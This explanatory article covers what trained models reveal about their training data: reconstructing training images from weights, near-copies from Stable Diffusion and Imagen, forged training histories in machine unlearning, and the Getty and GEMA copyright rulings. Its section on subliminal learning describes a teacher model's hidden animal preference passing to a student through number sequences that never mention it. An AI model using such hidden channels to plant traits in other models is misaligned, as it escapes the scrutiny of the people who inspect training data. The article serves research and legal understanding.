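θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + …

where θ is the list of all the weights. For each training example, y is 1 or −1 depending on its class, and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The multiplier λ is never negative, and it is zero unless the example lies on the margin, meaning that the network classifies it less decisively than the rest. The weights are therefore a sum of contributions from the examples on the margin.

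For example, a classifier with the output w1·x1 + w2·x2 has a gradient with respect to its weights equal to the input (x1, x2). Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) and (3, −2) in the positive class and (0, 1) in the negative class. The smallest weights that give outputs of at least 1 for the positive examples and at most −1 for the negative one are (1, −1). The equation gives these weights as (1, 0) minus (0, 1). The output for (3, −2) is 5, well above the margin of 1, so its λ is zero. The final weights would be the same without this example, so nobody could recover it from them.

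Even the two examples on the margin can't be recovered here, because a single positive example at (0.5, −0.5) would also have led to the weights (1, −1). Haim and colleagues' networks had far more weights. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the unknowns include about 1.5 million colour values, but the equation has to hold for each of the network's 4.1 million or so weights. That doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and the researchers say it isn't entirely clear why their search finds real training images.

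For each of two networks trained on 500 images, the researchers show the 45 best reconstructions. They report recovering dozens of images but give no total. The reconstructions came from 100 searches that each produced 1,000 candidates, many of them noise. The researchers picked the best by comparing the candidates with the training images, so someone with only the weights would need another way to tell real images from noise. Simpler methods did much worse. Maximizing or minimizing the output gave blurry pictures that probably resembled class averages. Displaying the first layer's weights as pictures, as Pomerleau had done, revealed no more than three or four training images.

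Recovery became harder with more training images and worked best when the first layer's initial weights were unusually small. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, a more standard training procedure and 5,000 images. It left convolutional networks and the whole of CIFAR-10 to future work, so neither paper shows that anyone could recover ImageNet photographs from a network like InceptionV1.

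### Near-copies from image generators

Image generators are much larger and learn from many more images. Most of those in use were diffusion models when Nasr, Hayes and colleagues studied them in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text description.

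Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, had 890 million weights and 160 million training images, or fewer than six weights per image. Haim and colleagues' network had about 8,000 per image. Stable Diffusion can't have stored all its training images in full, but it could have stored some of them. Nasr and colleagues looked for generated images that matched a particular training image almost pixel for pixel, so a new picture of Barack Obama did not count, even if he was recognizable.

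They tried the most duplicated training images and, separately, the most unusual ones. They did the same for Imagen, a generator from Google with two billion weights:

| Generator | Training images tried | Near-copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 by pixel distance, 109 including those judged by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
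| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes more, which they attribute to its size, longer training and smaller training set. The first and third rows can't be compared fairly, because the 1,000 most duplicated images probably have more copies each than the top 350,000. The results for unusual images support their conclusion better, but they rest on only three near-copies.

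Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but this figure exaggerates the role of duplicates because the search started with duplicated images. In a fairer test, generators trained on CIFAR-10 produced about a million images, which included near-copies of 1,280 training images. After the researchers removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained the generators, the number fell to 986. Duplicates therefore contribute to memorization but are not necessary for it. The three unusual images recovered from Imagen each appeared only once in its training data.

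Removing duplicates has not solved the problem in larger generators either. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from several newer generators, including Midjourney v4. He found that even generators trained on deduplicated collections produce largely intact copies. These are harder to detect because one has to mask part of the image before comparing it with the original.

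Some images also seem easier to memorize than others. Nasr and colleagues trained a different type of generator on half of CIFAR-10, and it memorized 361 images. The diffusion models had memorized 244 of those images, whereas chance would predict an overlap of about 10.

One of their experiments directly tested whether a generator reproduces an image better after training on it. They covered the left half of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had generators fill in the missing part. The results were substantially closer to the original when the generator had trained on that image. Training also leaves traces of images that nobody can extract. By comparing a generator with others trained on random halves of the collection, the researchers identified 71% of its training images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others.

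A near-copy of a training example is much stronger evidence of an output's source than an influence estimate is. But if the training data contain 100 copies of a photograph, leaving out any one of them will hardly change the output. A method that scores each example separately could therefore give every copy a low score, even though the copies together account for the output. In that case, it is more useful to ask how the output would change if all the copies were left out.

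These experiments also used information beyond the weights. The searches in Stable Diffusion started from known captions, and the CIFAR-10 experiments compared generated images with the training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction depended on such information. The results show that a generator can reproduce some of its training images, but not that someone with only the generator could tell which images were copies.

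### A preference passed on through numbers

Unlike a near-copy, an output can have nothing visible in common with the training data that caused it. Cloud and colleagues found such a case in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal such as cats, and had it continue number sequences like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the teacher's output. That output never mentioned the animal, but the student sometimes acquired the same preference. Asked for its favourite animal, it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

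This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

A toy model shows how a preference could pass from teacher to student this way. Suppose the model continues a sequence with the number 10 + c + h and gives the word "cat" a score of 2h, where c and h both start at 0. The instruction to love cats raises the teacher's h to 1, so the teacher writes 11. The student gets no instruction and is trained to write 11. Because c and h affect the number equally, gradient steps raise both by the same amount, and training ends with each at 0.5. The student now writes 11, and its score for "cat" has risen from 0 to 1.

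In a network where h contributed to the score for "dog" instead, the same numbers would have produced a preference for dogs. The transfer in this example depends on the teacher and student using h for the same purpose, as they would if they started with the same weights.

A text search such as OLMoTrace could not find the source of the student's answer, because the word "cat" is not in the fine-tuning data. An influence estimate might correctly rank the number sequences highly, but reading them would not explain the preference. The preference comes from the teacher's instruction, which the student never saw, so explaining it would require a record of how the data were generated as well as the data themselves.

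It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. If that is right, the preference depends on the training method as well as the data. The paper studies open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its own, so the claim is harder to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

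### Different training data, same weights

A record of the teacher's instruction would explain the student's preference. The weights alone may not be enough even to determine which examples a network trained on. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its output. It starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway toward the next example:

| Examples in order | Weight after each step | Final weight without the first example |
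|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6 | 1, then 3.5 | 3 |
| 3, then 5.5 | 1.5, then 3.5 | 2.75 |
| 6, then 2 | 3, then 2.5 | 1 |

The first two runs end with the same weight, although they have no examples in common. The credit for the first example is 0.5 in one run and 0.75 in the other, and someone who has only the final weight cannot tell which value is right. The third run uses the same data as the first in the opposite order and ends with a different weight.

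*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines machine unlearning, the attempt to remove an example's effect from a trained model. A natural test of success is whether the model could have resulted from training without the example, but a model might pass this test even if its owner had done nothing to remove the example's effect.

To see why, suppose that each step uses the average of a small batch of examples, as is usual in training. A batch of 1 and 3 has the same average as a batch of 0 and 4, so both move the weight by the same amount. An owner who wants to hide the 3 could replace the first batch with the second in the record, so that the 3 never appears. Every intermediate weight would still match the real run. The paper calls such substitutes forging examples. It concludes that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for instance by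 restricting the training process so that such substitutes are harder to find. It adds that they also pose a wider problem for attributing predictions, right or wrong, to training data.

One objection is that a real batch's gradient has millions of entries, which makes it harder to match than the gradient for a single weight. A substitute batch will usually match it only approximately, and the errors may build up over many steps. An auditor could then reject the false history, but would have to decide how large a mismatch rounding error could explain.

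Some training histories are possible but implausible. If a generator reproduces a photograph almost pixel for pixel, it very likely trained on that photograph or a copy of it. Ambiguity about the training data matters more for examples that leave little trace, such as (3, −2) in the classifier above, which could be absent without changing the final weights.

Whether the ambiguity is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen their data may be satisfied if the same weights could have come from other data, but that won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether a company actually used the data.

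### What a training log restores

In the table above, two runs lead to the same weight, so even in principle we can't recover the history from the weight alone. In practice, the history is often lost because nobody recorded the data, their order or the random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. The starting weights usually depend on a seed as well.

A log of this information, along with the training settings and the software, would let researchers repeat the run and compare the result with the existing network. They could also repeat it without one training example, keeping everything else the same, or follow the run backward with MAGIC. In the small example, the log would record that the data were 2 and then 6, so the credit for the 2 is 0.5.

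Repeating a training run may not reproduce the weights exactly, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and the rounding can change with the order of the additions. If copies of the weights are saved at intervals, researchers can check or repeat a short stretch of training instead of the whole run. To guard against forged histories, someone other than the owner would have to receive the log, or a digital fingerprint of it, during training.

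Even with a perfect log of what happened, researchers would have to calculate what each example contributed. For the student model, the log would also need to include the instruction to the teacher.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. Stability did not deny copying Getty's images for training, but argued that it had not done so in the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, a legal commentary, reports that Getty struggled to establish what had happened and where, partly because Stability had kept limited records. Getty dropped its claim about training after Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had taken place on servers abroad.

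### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

On 4 November 2025, the High Court ruled that Stable Diffusion, which Stability had brought into the country, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that the judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and found that the model never had.

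A week later, the Regional Court of Munich I reached a different conclusion about language models. GEMA, which manages music authors' rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns across the training data and do not store particular texts. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that simple requests for the lyrics produced large parts of them almost word for word, and that the court considered these passages too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

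The court therefore treated the memorized lyrics in the model's weights as copies. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, storing them as probabilities made no difference. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that an exception for text and data mining applied, because it read the exception as covering temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model.

OpenAI's description of its models does not rule out copying. Suppose a model gives each correct next word of a song a probability of 99%. Although the model's weights contain only numbers, a program that always picks the most probable next word will reproduce the song exactly.

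OpenAI also argued that GEMA should have to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The court did not require this, since the model could produce recognizable lyrics in response to a simple request. This standard was realistic because output can show that a model has memorized a text, whereas researchers have had trouble showing that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The Munich judges saw output nearly identical to the original works. In London, Getty had also dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's output, so the ruling on copies was mainly about the model itself. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model contains a copy should depend on the work. Stable Diffusion could reproduce about a hundred of the images they tried, but their search found no copies of the vast majority. They note that technical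 and legal experts disagree about whether such memorization means that a network "contains" its training data.

The Munich court took the same position in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. The comparison works for a song that the model can reproduce, but not for everything in the training data. An MP3 file stores one recording for playback, whereas a model's weights result from all its training data together and reproduce only some of it.

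Neither of the November rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the Munich court misunderstood how AI models work. In London, the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy, as Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports. That appeal will leave some questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Because Getty dropped its claim about training, the Court of Appeal is unlikely to decide whether training a model on copyrighted photographs in the United Kingdom would be lawful.
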